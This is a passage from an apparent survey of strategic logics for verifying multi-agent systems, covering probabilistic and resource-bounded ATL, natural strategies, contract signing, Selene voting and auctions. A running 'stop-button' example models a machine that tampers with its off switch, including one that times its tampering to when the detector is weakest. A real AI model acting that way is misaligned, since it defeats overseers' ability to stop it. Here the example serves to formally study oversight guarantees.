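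One way to handle larger systems is assume-guarantee reasoning, which checks each component separately against a simplified description of the rest. *Towards Assume-Guarantee Verification of Abilities in Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems* (Jamroga, Kurpiewski and Mikulski, 2025) extends this method to PATL with imperfect information. Some of its schemes need a new variant of ATL, which expresses that a coalition can enforce no more than φ, whereas standard ATL expresses that it can enforce at least φ. The schemes are sound for deterministic strategies with or without memory, so they can establish some guarantees even for coalitions with perfect recall, where no algorithm can decide every case.

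Other logics compare probabilities with each other instead of with a fixed threshold. *A Hyperlogic for Strategies in Stochastic Games (Extended Version)* (Gerlach, Löding and Ábrahám, 2025) presents HyperSt², which can state that a strategy is optimal. The formula compares two runs of the game with the same opponent and requires the chosen strategy to do at least as well in one run as any alternative does in the other. Model checking is undecidable in general but decidable if strategies have bounded memory. Strategy logic also has a probabilistic version for agents with perfect information.

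### Where the probabilities come from

All these methods take the probabilities in the model as given. The probabilities may be known for a coin or a random-number generator, but someone has to estimate them for a detector or the weather.

In *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems for Ballistic Rocket Flight*, Kurpiewski, Michalczyk and colleagues (2025) modelled the Perun rocket of the Polish company SpaceForest. The rocket's control system can keep the engine running or disengage it. Each state in the model records the time, position, velocity and orientation. They estimated the probability of each transition as its share of the transitions observed from the same state under the same action, in test flights and simulator runs. A state is "good" if the rocket is close enough to its planned trajectory.

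In the model without probabilities, the rocket could always finish in a good state. With probabilities and perfect information, it could do so with probability at least 0.25 at three levels of detail, but never with probability 0.9. At the finest level, with 11,210 states, the checker found no answer within four hours. A strategy that succeeds on every path succeeds with probability 1, so the result without probabilities cannot be a worst-case guarantee about the same behaviour. That model may also have let the rocket choose the weather.

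The results also depended on the length of a time step. Kurpiewski and colleagues asked whether the rocket could ensure, with probability at least 0.5, that it is in a good state whenever its engine is disengaged. With perfect information, the answer was yes for steps of 1 second, no for 0.5, yes for 0.2 and no for 0.1. Since the rocket is the same in all four models, at least two of the answers result from how the model divides up time.

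Counting also leaves statistical uncertainty. If a detector catches nine of ten attempts, the estimate is 0.9, but a standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.56 to 0.997. With 90 catches in 100 attempts, it runs from about 0.82 to 0.95. A finer model widens these intervals because it spreads the same flights over more states.

*Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) therefore replaces exact probabilities with intervals and assumes the worst values within them. If the detection rate is between 0.85 and 0.95, O can guarantee G safe with probability 0.85. The method's implementation in PRISM-games covers both opposed goals and equilibria.

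Intervals help when nobody knows the exact detection rate, but M may also be able to influence it. If M can tell when the detector is weak and tamper only then, O can't rely on an average rate of 0.9. The modeller then has to let M choose when to tamper, and O's guarantee falls to the detection rate at the detector's weakest moment.

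## What can agents guarantee on a limited budget?

In the original stop-button game, ⟨⟨O⟩⟩G safe is true because O can press the button as soon as M tampers. ATL does not account for whether O has the resources to press it, how much energy a robot has left, how much money a bidder can spend, how long a plan takes, or how complicated the plan is to follow. A formula can therefore be true even though no agent with ordinary resources could carry out the required strategy.

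### Actions with costs

Resource logics attach costs to actions and give the coalition a budget. *Model-Checking for Resource-Bounded ATL with Production and Consumption of Resources* (Alechina, Logan and colleagues, 2015) defines the logic RB±ATL. Its formula ⟨⟨Aᵇ⟩⟩φ means that coalition A has a strategy that makes φ true whatever the other agents do, without its cost ever exceeding b. The budget b sets an amount for each resource. If all the amounts are infinite, the formula has its ordinary ATL meaning. Every agent always has an idle action that costs nothing. Only the coalition's own actions count towards the cost, so its opponents have unlimited resources.

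Suppose pressing uses 3 units of O's energy and waiting uses none. With a budget of 3, O can guarantee G safe from "run" by waiting and then pressing if M tampers. The machine is then caught, and O can wait forever without using more energy. With a budget of 2, O can never press, so M can tamper and cause harm. So at "run", ⟨⟨O³⟩⟩G safe is true and ⟨⟨O²⟩⟩G safe is false.

Actions can also produce resources. Suppose that in "run" O has a third action, "charge", which works like waiting but produces 1 unit. A budget of 2 is now enough, because O can charge at the first step and have 3 units before it needs to press. A budget of 1 is not enough, because M may tamper at the first step, and O would then have only 2 units. O also cannot press first and make up the shortfall by charging later, because Alechina and colleagues apply the limit after every step, not just to the final total.

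Their example has two resources, r₁ and r₂, and shows how much a partner can help. Agent 1's opening action uses 1 unit of r₂ and produces 2 units of r₁, and its final action uses 5 units of r₁. Alone, agent 1 needs a budget of 3 units of r₁ and 1 of r₂. But agent 2 can return the game to the start with an action that uses 1 unit of r₁ and produces 1 of r₂, so each round trip gives the pair 1 more unit of r₁. Together they need only 1 unit of r₂, because four opening actions and three returns leave them with 4 × 2 − 3 = 5 units of r₁.

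### Fresh or remaining resources

Bulling and Farwer (2010) introduced a more general family of logics, RAL, in *On the (Un-)Decidability of Model Checking Resource-Bounded Agents*. Each agent has its own endowment of resources, and a formula can also limit the opponents' resources. A strategic claim either gives the agents fresh resources or lets them use only what they have left.

Suppose that O has 3 units and can use 1 to check the machine's logs, which otherwise has the same effect as waiting. After checking once, O can still stop the machine if it gets a fresh budget of 3 units, but not if it has only the remaining 2. The remaining budget is the right choice for modeling a battery, and a fresh one for an allowance that someone renews. RB±ATL always uses fresh budgets.

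Agents in RAL may lack an idle action that uses no resources, so a path can end because no agent has enough resources for the next step. One version of the semantics ignores such paths. In an example from Bulling and Farwer, this version counts agent 1 as able to reach its goal, although on one path it runs out of resources first. This version would be a poor choice for checking whether a vehicle arrives before it runs out of fuel.

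### Why production makes checking harder

If actions only consume resources, the remaining budget can only shrink, so a finite model has finitely many combinations of state and remaining budget. Alechina and colleagues give an algorithm for this case. Its running time is linear in the number of transitions and, if budgets are written in unary, polynomial in the length of the formula, with an exponent that grows with the number of resources.

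With production, stocks can grow without limit, so there are infinitely many combinations. RB±ATL is still decidable because an algorithm can detect useful loops. As it searches for a way to reach a goal, it tracks the coalition's stock. If play returns to an earlier state with no more resources than before, the loop gained nothing, so the algorithm abandons that branch. If play returns with more of one resource and no less of any other, the coalition can repeat the loop as often as it likes, so the algorithm treats that resource as unlimited. In the example with two agents, this happens to r₁ after the first round trip. The search must end because in any infinite sequence of stocks, some later stock is at least as large as an earlier one in every resource.

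Model checking for RB±ATL is 2EXPTIME-complete, as it is for ATL*. Alechina and colleagues show that polynomial space is enough if there is only one resource. Any two amounts of that resource can be compared, so the algorithm can decide what to do as soon as a state repeats.

Small changes to the logic make model checking undecidable. In *On the Boundary of (Un)decidability*, Alechina, Bulling and colleagues (2015) use two-counter machines to explain why. Such a machine has two counters that hold natural numbers. It can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 if the counter is not zero, and test whether a counter is zero. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary two-counter machine halts.

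Two resources can represent the counters, where producing a unit adds one and consuming a unit subtracts one. Testing for zero is the hard part, because an agent can prove that a counter is above zero by consuming a unit, but no action requires a counter to be at zero. An agent could therefore falsely claim that a counter is at zero.

An opponent with limited resources can expose the false claim. In the model, agent 2 must copy every gain and loss of agent 1. Whenever agent 1 claims that a counter is at zero, agent 2 may take an action that uses one unit of that resource and leads to failure. Agent 2 has that unit only if the claim is false. Agent 1 can therefore guarantee reaching "halt" if and only if the machine halts. In RB±ATL, the same test could not distinguish true claims from false ones, because an opponent with unlimited resources could always take the action.

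The formula can use a claim about remaining resources in place of the opponent. It then requires agent 1 to reach "halt" without passing through any state where agent 1 itself has enough resources to take the step to failure. The results below assume that actions can produce resources and that every agent has an idle action that consumes none.

| Whose resources are limited | Resources in nested claims | Model checking |
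|---|---|---|
| the coalition's | fresh | decidable |
| the coalition's and its opponents' | fresh | undecidable, even with two agents |
| the coalition's | remaining | undecidable, even with one agent |

The last case becomes decidable if the formula never negates a strategic claim and has no strategic claims on the left of U. This restriction works only if agents can idle without using resources.

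Agents may also draw on a common pool of resources. *Model Checking Resource Bounded Systems with Shared Resources* (Bulling and Nguyen, 2015) proves that model checking is decidable with one shared resource of unlimited size and undecidable with two or more.

### Full tanks and empty batteries

Real tanks and batteries have a maximum capacity, which makes the number of possible stocks finite again. *Careful Autonomous Agents in Environments With Multiple Common Resources* (Condurache, Jitaru and colleagues, 2022) studies cooperative rational synthesis for agents who share several resources and must never let any resource fall below zero. The problem is undecidable with unlimited storage, but no harder than ordinary LTL synthesis when each resource has a maximum capacity.

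A capacity limit can also change which equilibria exist. In one of their games, the system reaches its goal only if player 3 gives up its own goal. With unlimited storage, when player 3 has to decide, the players have enough resources for it to pursue its own goal, so no equilibrium achieves the system's goal. If each resource has a capacity of 3, they have too little of the first resource at that point, and replenishing it would exhaust the second. Player 3 then cannot gain by deviating, and an equilibrium achieves the system's goal.

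*Resource Logics with a Diminishing Resource* (2018) considers systems with a resource that every action consumes and none produces, such as a wireless sensor's battery, a satellite's propellant, or time if each step uses one unit. The agents can take only finitely many steps before this resource runs out, so model checking is decidable even for full RAL. For RB±ATL, the complexity of model checking falls from 2EXPTIME to PSPACE if budgets are written in unary.

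### Strategies that a person could follow

A strategy can require few resources to carry out and still be too complicated to remember. In *Reasoning about Natural Strategic Ability*, Jamroga, Malvone and Murano (2017) give the example of a ticket machine, which is practically useless if customers can buy the right ticket only by following a very complex strategy.

Their logic, NatATL, therefore limits the size of the strategy. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩≤ᵏφ means that A can guarantee φ with a natural strategy of size at most k. A memoryless natural strategy is an ordered list of rules, each with a condition on the current state and an action. The agent follows the first rule whose condition is true and whose action is available. The last rule applies in every state and tells the agent to do nothing. A customer could use these rules:

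1. If you have no ticket and have not selected one, select one.
2. If you have no ticket and have selected one, pay.
3. Otherwise, do nothing.

Jamroga and colleagues discuss three measures of size: the number of different propositions in the conditions, the length of the longest condition, and the total length of all conditions. They use the third. The first condition, ¬ticket ∧ ¬selected, has five symbols, the second has four, and the last, "true", counts as one, for a total of 10. The second condition can be shortened to ¬ticket, because the first rule already covers customers who have not selected a ticket. This reduces the total to 8.

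In the stop-button game, O can guarantee G safe with a strategy of size 2, made up of the rules "if tampering, press" and "otherwise, wait". The only strategy of size 1 is to always wait, which fails. Jamroga and colleagues suggest measuring the difficulty of a computer game by the size of its smallest winning strategy.

For agents with memory, the conditions are patterns that the whole history must match. In one example strategy, a gold digger digs as long as every state so far has been safe. When danger first appears, the digger shoots if armed and runs otherwise, and hides if the danger continues. These rules have a total size of 27.

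Memory can help natural strategies even under perfect information, where it makes no difference in ordinary ATL. A rule with memory can treat two states with the same propositions differently if the states before them differed, while a memoryless rule can test only the propositions in the current state.

The table gives the complexity of model checking. The class Σ₂ᴾ is like NP, but its algorithms can also get immediate answers to NP questions.

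| Size limit | Formula | Memoryless rules | Rules with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| fixed in advance | any | in P | in Δ₂ᴾ |
| part of the input | one strategic claim | NP-complete | in Σ₂ᴾ |
| part of the input | nested claims | Δ₂ᴾ-complete | in Δ₃ᴾ |

For memoryless rules with a fixed limit k, the algorithm tries every list of rules and checks each one like any other memoryless strategy. Jamroga and colleagues bound the number of lists by roughly p to the power k², where p is the number of propositions. This bound is polynomial in p, but for ten propositions it is a billion at k = 3 and 10²⁵ at k = 5.

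### Rule size, action costs and degrees of truth

*When Natural Strategies Meet Fuzziness and Resource-Bounded Actions* (Aruta, Improta and colleagues, 2026) introduces HumanATL, a logic that limits both the size k of the rules and the total cost b of the actions. Agents cannot replenish their budget. Propositions have degrees of truth between 0 and 1, so a state can be safe to degree 0.8. "And" takes the lower of two values, "or" takes the higher, and "not" subtracts the value from 1. G safe has the value 0.6 on a path whose states are safe to degrees 0.8 and 0.6. The value of a strategic claim is the worst-case value of the best strategy within both limits.

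For memoryless rules, the additions make model checking no harder than it is for NatATL. It is in P if both limits are fixed, NP-complete for a single strategic claim, and Δ₂ᴾ-complete in general. For rules with memory, model checking is in PSPACE. The results for variable limits assume that k and b are written in unary.

In the extended version (2025), Aruta and colleagues apply their tool to a drone that must carry an object to a rescue zone while keeping its distance from a pursuer. The drone has 5 units of energy. Moving right uses 3 and ascending uses 2, and the tool finds a strategy with one rule for each move. The example allows a strategy size of 2, but the two conditions have three symbols by the paper's definition, so this limit seems to apply to the number of rules instead. The energy check also seems to count each rule's action only once, although a drone that had to move right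 twice before ascending would need 8 units. By default, the tool counts a formula as satisfied only if its value is 1.

The work on NatATL and HumanATL did not test whether people can follow these strategies. Jamroga and colleagues argue from the general observation that people handle complex plans badly. Aruta and colleagues ran their experiments only on models and leave a better account of "naturalness" to future work. Total length may be a poor measure of difficulty. In the ticket machine example, the shorter list works only if the customer reads the rules in order, since anyone who starts with the second rule will try to pay before selecting a ticket. A test with human operators would have to check whether larger strategies lead to more errors.

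### Long-run averages

A budget suits a task that ends, but the designer of a system that runs indefinitely may care more about average performance. In August 2026, Najib introduced a logic that adds mean-payoff conditions to ATL*. Its formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩_Λ ψ means that, whatever the other agents do, A has a single strategy that achieves the temporal goal ψ and meets the conditions Λ, such as "the long-run average reward is at least 1/3".

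An agent's ability to guarantee a temporal property and its ability to guarantee an average reward must be checked together. Suppose an agent must choose once between two final states. In one, p remains true forever but the reward is 0. In the other, the reward is 1 at every step but p is false. The agent can guarantee either G p or an average reward of 1, but not both.

The two warehouse robots from the first section show how a designer can find the best guarantee. Each delivery adds 4 points to the score of the bay it serves, and each visit to the recovery state takes 1 point from each bay. If other traffic blocks the aisle whenever it can, the robots have to pass through recovery before every delivery. By alternating between the bays, they make one delivery to each in six steps. Each bay gains 4 points from its delivery and loses 2 from the two recovery visits, for an average of 1/3 point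 per step. The robots cannot guarantee both bays a higher average, because each delivery adds at most 2 points to the combined score and takes at least three steps, which limits the combined average to 2/3 point per step.

A long-run average does not replace a budget, because it ignores whatever happens in any finite period. A strategy could spend a million units on the first day without affecting its average. Ignoring past spending also makes nested claims easier to check, because their truth depends only on the current state.

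Model checking is 2EXPTIME-complete with conditions on a single reward, as it is for ATL*. The complexity is the same with several rewards if strategies have finite memory, but Najib leaves the case of perfect recall open.

The distinction matters because some averages require unlimited memory. Suppose a machine earns 1 point for each step of work and nothing for each step of inspection, and it must be inspected infinitely often. If one step in every 100 is an inspection, the average is 0.99, and the machine has to count to about 100. An average of exactly 1 is possible only if inspections become ever rarer, which requires unlimited memory. Najib proves that finite memory is enough for any threshold strictly below the best value achievable with perfect recall, but the memory needed can grow in proportion to the threshold's denominator.

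## How are voting and security protocols specified?

Strategic logics suit security protocols because the protocols' requirements concern what someone can achieve against others who may cheat. *Automated Verification of Multi-Agent Systems* (Dima and Jamroga, 2022) describes security roughly as unauthorised users being unable to complete certain tasks, and functionality as authorised users being able to complete theirs.

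### Signing a contract at a distance

Alice and Bob want to sign a contract over a network. Neither wants to sign first, because the other could take the signature and withhold their own. They could send their signatures to a trusted third party T, which forwards them once it has both, but T would then have to handle every contract. In an optimistic protocol, the signers exchange messages directly and contact T only if something goes wrong. T then either completes the exchange or aborts it.

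A protocol is fair if neither signer can get the other's signature and withhold their own. Let sig_A mean that Bob has Alice's signature, and sig_B that Alice has Bob's. The lecture slides *Game-Based Verification of Contract Signing Protocols* express fairness to Alice as

¬⟨⟨B,Com⟩⟩F (sig_A ∧ ¬⟨⟨A⟩⟩F sig_B).

Bob and the communication channels (Com) must have no joint strategy to reach a state where Bob has Alice's signature and Alice can no longer make sure of getting his. Alice (A) is honest, meaning she makes only the moves the protocol allows, while Bob may deviate from it. Including Com in the coalition lets Bob delay messages as he likes. Without Com, the requirement would be weaker, because it would rule out only strategies that succeed for Bob however the channels behave.

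A protocol that never sends any messages is fair, so a designer should also require ⟨⟨A,B⟩⟩F (sig_A ∧ sig_B). A third requirement, timeliness, is that Alice can always end her part in the protocol, written as ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F stop_A.

Timeliness also makes fairness easier to check. The model checker MOCHA does not provide a counterexample for every false ATL formula, but it does for invariants, which are conditions that every reachable state must satisfy. Chadha, Kremer and Scedrov (2005), in *Formal analysis of multi-party contract signing*, therefore checked the invariant

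⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G (stop_A → (sig_A → sig_B)).

One invariant for a signature-exchange protocol is that if Alice has stopped and Bob has her signature, then she has his. This is too weak on its own. Suppose Alice sends her signature first and may stop only when Bob's arrives. If Bob never replies, Alice waits forever, and the invariant holds because she never stops. In a timely protocol, however, Alice can always reach a state where she has stopped, and the invariant ensures that she then has Bob's signature if he has hers. Chadha and colleagues proved that for timely protocols the invariant is equivalent to ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G (sig_A → ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F sig_B).

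MOCHA assumes perfect information, which can hide a flaw in a protocol. Suppose T forwards Bob's signature only if Alice sends the same bit that Bob has secretly chosen. The fairness formula is true under perfect information, although Alice has no uniform strategy for sending the right bit.

### Control over the outcome

Suppose Alice wants to sell her house to Charlie. She starts signing a contract with Bob, proves to Charlie that Bob is taking part, and uses this to raise Charlie's offer while she remains free to drop Bob. Garay, Jakobsson and MacKenzie, in *Abuse-Free Optimistic Contract Signing*, introduced abuse-freeness to exclude such behaviour. No party may ever be able to prove to an outsider that it can choose whether the contract becomes valid. The slides express this as

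¬⟨⟨A⟩⟩F (proof ∧ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F sig_B ∧ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F (aborted ∧ ¬⟨⟨B⟩⟩F sig_A)).

Alice cannot reach a state where she has proof for Charlie, can still complete the contract, and can still abort it for good.

Without "proof", the formula would express a stronger requirement called balance, which some protocols cannot meet. Chadha and colleagues cite a theorem that if one of two signers is willing to wait for some time before contacting T, the other signer will at some point have the power to decide the outcome. The protocol can then only prevent that other signer from proving that they have this power.

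In *Game Analysis of Abuse-Free Contract Signing* (2002), Kremer and Raskin checked two protocols with MOCHA, found ambiguities in the definition of abuse-freeness, and proposed a stronger one. Under the new definition, a signer who can prove that the other is taking part must no longer be able to make the exchange fail. *A Game-Based Verification of Non-Repudiation and Fair Exchange Protocols* (Kremer and Raskin, 2003) uses the same method for non-repudiation protocols, which give both sides evidence of who sent and received a message.

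Kähler, Küsters and Wilke (2006), in *A Dolev-Yao-based Definition of Abuse-free Protocols*, point out that Kremer and Raskin decided by hand which states would convince Charlie. Kähler and colleagues instead use a test that Charlie can perform on a message. Under their definition, a protocol by Asokan, Shoup and Waidner is open to abuse, while the one by Garay and colleagues is abuse-free. They also found that both protocols lose balance if T receives an abort request and a completion request at the same time, because granting either one puts a signer at a disadvantage.

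### Flaws that depend on the number of signers

With more than two signers, T sometimes has to reverse an earlier decision to abort, because the signer who asked for it may have dishonestly continued with the protocol. Chadha and colleagues examined a protocol that Garay and MacKenzie had published in 1999 for any number of signers. They found no unfairness with three signers, but with four, three dishonest signers could cheat the fourth:

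1. The first asks T to abort, but continues to take part.
2. The second asks T to complete the contract. T refuses, but the request puts the honest signer on a list that T uses to decide later requests.
3. The others stop replying, so the honest signer asks T to complete the contract. T refuses because of the list.
4. The third dishonest signer makes the same request, and T grants it.

The third dishonest signer now has the honest signer's signature, and the honest signer has nothing. Chadha and colleagues found the first attack of this kind by hand, through an error in the original proof of correctness, and MOCHA found seven more. Two dishonest signers could also let one honest signer get all the signatures and the other none, although the dishonest signers gained nothing themselves.

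With three signers, the protocol was fair but not abuse-free. When T refused a request, its reply listed everyone it had refused so far. Signer 1 could receive such a reply only after sending T promises from both other signers, so the reply proved that signer 3 had taken part. Leaving out the list solves the problem.

To detect this flaw with their main formula, Chadha and colleagues had to model a signer 3 who was willing to wait. They added a "timeouts" player that decides how long signer 3 waits before contacting T. The abuse-freeness formula was true when only signers 1 and 2 formed the coalition, and false when the timeouts player joined them.

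Chadha and colleagues also rewrote T's rules, and MOCHA found no errors in the new version with three or four signers. But Zhang, Zhang and colleagues report in *Game-Based Verification of Multi-Party Contract Signing Protocols* that Mukhamedov and Ryan later showed this version to be unfair with five or more. Zhang and colleagues checked Mukhamedov and Ryan's own protocol with up to five signers, and it passed. With five signers, a single model was too large to check for fairness, so they built a separate model for each possible pattern of attack. They also found and fixed a fairness flaw in another published protocol for three signers.

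More recently, *Strategic Reasoning for BitML Smart Contracts* (Bellomarini, Favorito and Galano) applied ATL* to contracts on the Bitcoin network. Its models assume imperfect information and perfect recall, but model checking remains decidable for a large class of contracts because all actions are public.

### Four requirements on elections

Election specifications need knowledge operators as well as strategic ones, because a coercer can punish or reward voters only for what the coercer finds out. In the formulas below, v is a voter, c is a coercer who demands a vote for candidate 1, and voted_{v,i} means v voted for candidate i. "Exposed" means v's vote can be worked out from the published result and any votes that others have disclosed, as when everyone votes for the same candidate.

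| Requirement | Meaning | Possible formula |
|---|---|---|
| Ballot secrecy | v can vote for any candidate i without c learning it, unless v's vote is exposed | ⟨⟨v⟩⟩F (end ∧ voted_{v,i} ∧ (K_c voted_{v,i} → exposed)), for every i |
| Receipt-freeness | v cannot prove to c how she voted, even if she wants to | ¬⟨⟨c,v⟩⟩F (end ∧ ⋁ᵢ K_c voted_{v,i}) |
| Coercion resistance | c cannot make sure of detecting disobedience | ¬⟨⟨c⟩⟩F (end ∧ (¬voted_{v,1} → K_c ¬voted_{v,1})) |
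| Voter verifiability | v can find out whether the system recorded her vote correctly | ⟨⟨v⟩⟩F (K_v recorded_v ∨ K_v ¬recorded_v) |

The formula for coercion resistance follows a scheme in *Model Checking the SELENE E-Voting Protocol in Multi-Agent Logics*, by Jamroga, Knapik and Kurpiewski. Verifiability and receipt-freeness are in tension, because the voter v must be able to check her vote without being able to show the coercer c the result.

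Small changes to these formulas produce different requirements. The formula for receipt-freeness includes v in the coalition because she may want to sell her vote. Without her, it would require only that c cannot be sure of learning her vote when she may try to hide it. A promise to vote for candidate 1 does not give c knowledge of her vote, since K_c also covers the states in which she breaks that promise.

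*Natural Strategic Abilities in Voting Protocols* (2020) notes that receipt-freeness may fail even if c can only detect disobedience, without learning the actual vote. With three candidates, for example, c may know that v did not choose candidate 1 but not which of the other two she chose. The paper also uses NatATL, a logic that limits the size of a strategy, so verifiability can require that v is able to check her vote by following a few simple rules.

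The formula for coercion resistance means only that c cannot guarantee detection. A stronger requirement is that v can guarantee hiding her disobedience:

⟨⟨v⟩⟩F (end ∧ voted_{v,2} ∧ ¬K_c ¬voted_{v,1}).

Suppose there are two voters and c sees only the totals. If v votes for candidate 2, c detects it when the other voter also chooses candidate 2, but not when the other voter chooses candidate 1. So c cannot guarantee detecting the vote, and v cannot guarantee hiding it.

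Finally, the same formula can express different requirements, because the model determines what c observes. If c can watch v fill in her ballot, K_c holds for many more facts than if c sees only the published result.

### Checking the Selene protocol

In the voting protocol Selene, every vote has a tracker, a number that is initially secret even from the voter. The election authority publishes all votes next to their trackers before it lets voters learn their own trackers and look up their votes. A coerced voter can ask for a false tracker that points to a vote for the candidate the coercer demanded. This works only if somebody voted for that candidate.

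Jamroga and colleagues modelled the voters, one coercer, a system that hands out false trackers, and an environment that keeps time. The coercer can demand votes from a limited number of voters, and sees the published votes and any tracker that a voter shows. All agents use uniform memoryless strategies. Two formulas describe what the coercer might achieve against a group A of voters:

Φ₁ = ⟨⟨c⟩⟩F (end ∧ (⋀_{v∈A} ¬voted_{v,1} → K_c ⋁_{v∈A} ¬voted_{v,1}))

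Φ₂ = ⟨⟨c⟩⟩F (end ∧ (⋁_{v∈A} ¬voted_{v,1} → ⋁_{v∈A} K_c ¬voted_{v,1}))

Φ₁ means that if the whole group disobeys, the coercer will know that at least one of them did. Φ₂ means that if anyone in the group disobeys, the coercer will be able to identify at least one voter who did. A coercion-resistant protocol should make both formulas false.

The model checker MCMAS, which searches for an exact answer, needed about four minutes for a model with two voters, one candidate and 16,777 states. It did not finish any of the larger models within two hours. Jamroga and colleagues therefore also used two approximations. One checks a stronger condition that implies the formula, so if the condition holds, the formula is true. The other checks whether the coercer could succeed with perfect information, and if not, the formula is false. Otherwise the result is undecided.

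| Voters | Candidates | Voters the coercer can approach | States | Φ₁ | Φ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 22,365 | true | true |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 331,441 | undecided | false |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 596,577 | true | false |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 281,968 | undecided | false |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 146,001 | undecided | undecided |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | out of memory | – | – |

The models with three and four voters have shorter time limits, which keeps the number of states down. The first row is not very informative about coercion, because its voters have only one candidate. In the third row, Φ₁ is true because if both voters disobey, both published votes are for candidate 2, so the coercer knows that both disobeyed. If only one disobeys, the coercer may be unable to tell which one, so Φ₂ is false.

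When Φ₂ is false, the coercer has no strategy that always works, but may still succeed in some cases. Jamroga and colleagues therefore checked how often, in the states just after publication, the coercer could identify a disobedient voter given how the others had voted. With two voters, they confirmed that the coercer could do so in 25 per cent of these states for two candidates and in 44 per cent for three. These figures match the shares of vote combinations in which nobody chooses the demanded candidate, 1/4 and 4/9. In those cases, there is no vote for that candidate that a false tracker could point to.

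Kurpiewski, Jamroga and colleagues returned to Selene in *Verification of Multi-Agent Properties in Electronic Voting* (2022) with a larger model that also covers voters who vote again, though they write that it is still simpler than a real election. Another way to handle larger elections is to simplify the model and prove that the same ATL formulas remain true. *Bisimulations for Verifying Strategic Abilities with an Application to the ThreeBallot Voting* (2022) applies this method to ThreeBallot, a voting protocol that does not use cryptography.

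### Attacks outside the model

Models with very few voters can make coercion look easier than it is. If voters split evenly between two candidates, the number of ways to assign votes to voters that fit the published result grows from two with two voters to about 10²⁹ with 100. This uncertainty protects voters, but it also makes the coercer's knowledge harder to model. Small models can also miss attacks that need more participants. For example, some contract-signing protocols failed only with a fourth or fifth signer.

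The analysis also depends on which attackers the model includes. The Selene model has a single coercer, so it cannot show what two coercers could learn by demanding different votes from the same voter and comparing the results.

These models also assume that the cryptography is perfect. Chadha and colleagues model a single run of the protocol over private channels, and represent only which messages a signer needs before sending another. They note that earlier studies of two-party protocols found further flaws when several runs could overlap, or when actual signature schemes replaced ideal ones. In *Computationally Sound Analysis of a Probabilistic Contract Signing Protocol*, Aizatulin, Schnoor and Wilke prove that one protocol satisfies a probabilistic ATL formula for balance in an idealised model, then use a general theorem to extend the result to a model with realistic cryptography.

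## Can auctions and other mechanisms be specified this way?

The voting protocols in the previous section had to withstand coercers. But voters may also have reasons to misreport their preferences without being coerced, for example when their favourite candidate has no chance of winning. Economists study such incentives in mechanism design. A mechanism is a set of rules that turns the reports or actions of self-interested agents into an outcome and, usually, payments. Auctions and voting rules are mechanisms.

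Each agent has a type, often private, that determines how much it values each outcome. In an auction for one item, a bidder's type is simply what the item is worth to her. Her utility is the value of what she receives minus what she pays. Designers usually have four aims:

- **Strategy-proofness:** reporting the truth is never worse than lying, whatever the others report.
- **Efficiency:** the outcome has the highest possible total value to the agents. With one item, the bidder who values it most gets it.
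- **Individual rationality:** no agent loses by taking part.
- **Budget balance:** the payments add up to zero or, in the weak version, to at least zero, so the mechanism needs no outside money.

*Strategic Reasoning in Automated Mechanism Design* (Maubert, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea of checking such aims with strategic logics to a 2003 manifesto by Marc Pauly and Michael Wooldridge. Pauly and Wooldridge applied ATL to two voting systems and concluded that it represented preferences and equilibria inadequately. Strategy logic can express equilibria, but its goals are either achieved or not, whereas a bidder also cares how much she pays.

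### Formulas with numerical values

*Reasoning about Quality and Fuzziness of Strategic Behaviours* (Bouyer, Kupferman and colleagues, 2019) introduced SL[F], a strategy logic whose formulas have values between 0 and 1. The F stands for a set of functions, such as a weighted average, that the designer may use in formulas. For example, a formula can give a server two thirds of a point for granting a request at once and one third for granting it at the next step.

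Maubert and colleagues use values from −1 to 1, so that a formula can also represent losses. "False" is −1, "true" is 1, and "not" changes the sign. As in HumanATL, "and" takes the lower of two values, and G φ takes the lowest value of φ on the path. F φ takes the highest value of φ on the path. The quantifier ∃x takes the value under the best strategy x, and ∀x takes the value under the worst. Maubert and colleagues also add imperfect information and knowledge operators. K_a φ is the lowest value of φ among the states that agent a cannot distinguish from the actual one.

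Let util₁ be bidder 1's utility, and let "end" be 1 in final states and −1 elsewhere. The formula F (end ∧ util₁) then gives bidder 1's utility at the end of the auction, because "end ∧ util₁" is −1 until then. A strategy s is dominant for bidder 1 if this formula has the value 1:

∀x ∀y [(1,x)(2,y) F (end ∧ util₁) ≤ (1,s)(2,y) F (end ∧ util₁)].

The formula means that for every strategy x that bidder 1 might use instead of s, and every strategy y of bidder 2, bidder 1's final utility with x is at most her final utility with s. The comparison ≤ is a function with the value 1 if the inequality holds and −1 if it does not. An auction in which bidders report their values is strategy-proof if truthful bidding satisfies this condition for every bidder and every combination of true values.

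Strategies s₁ and s₂ form a Nash equilibrium if

∀x [(1,x)(2,s₂) F (end ∧ util₁) ≤ (1,s₁)(2,s₂) F (end ∧ util₁)]

has the value 1, and so does the matching formula for bidder 2. This means that as long as bidder 2 keeps to s₂, bidder 1 cannot gain by switching from s₁ to any x. Bidder 2's strategy is now fixed, while the first formula considered all of them.

### A second-price auction

Two bidders each submit a sealed bid for one item. The higher bidder wins and pays the other's bid, and bidder 1 wins ties. True values and bids can be 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8. The model has one starting state for each of the 16 pairs of true values, and the auction ends after one step. If bidder 1 values the item at 0.6, her utility is:

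| Bidder 1's bid | Rival bids 0.2 | Rival bids 0.4 | Rival bids 0.6 | Rival bids 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| **0.6 (truthful)** | **0.4** | **0.2** | **0** | **0** |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |

In every column, the truthful bid does at least as well as any other. A bidder who bids too low can miss the item at a good price, and one who bids too high can win it at a loss. For each bidder, the full check covers every combination of four true values, three false bids and four rival bids, which makes 48 comparisons. The truthful bid does at least as well in all of them, so the formula has the value 1. The truthful row also has no negative entries, as individual rationality requires.

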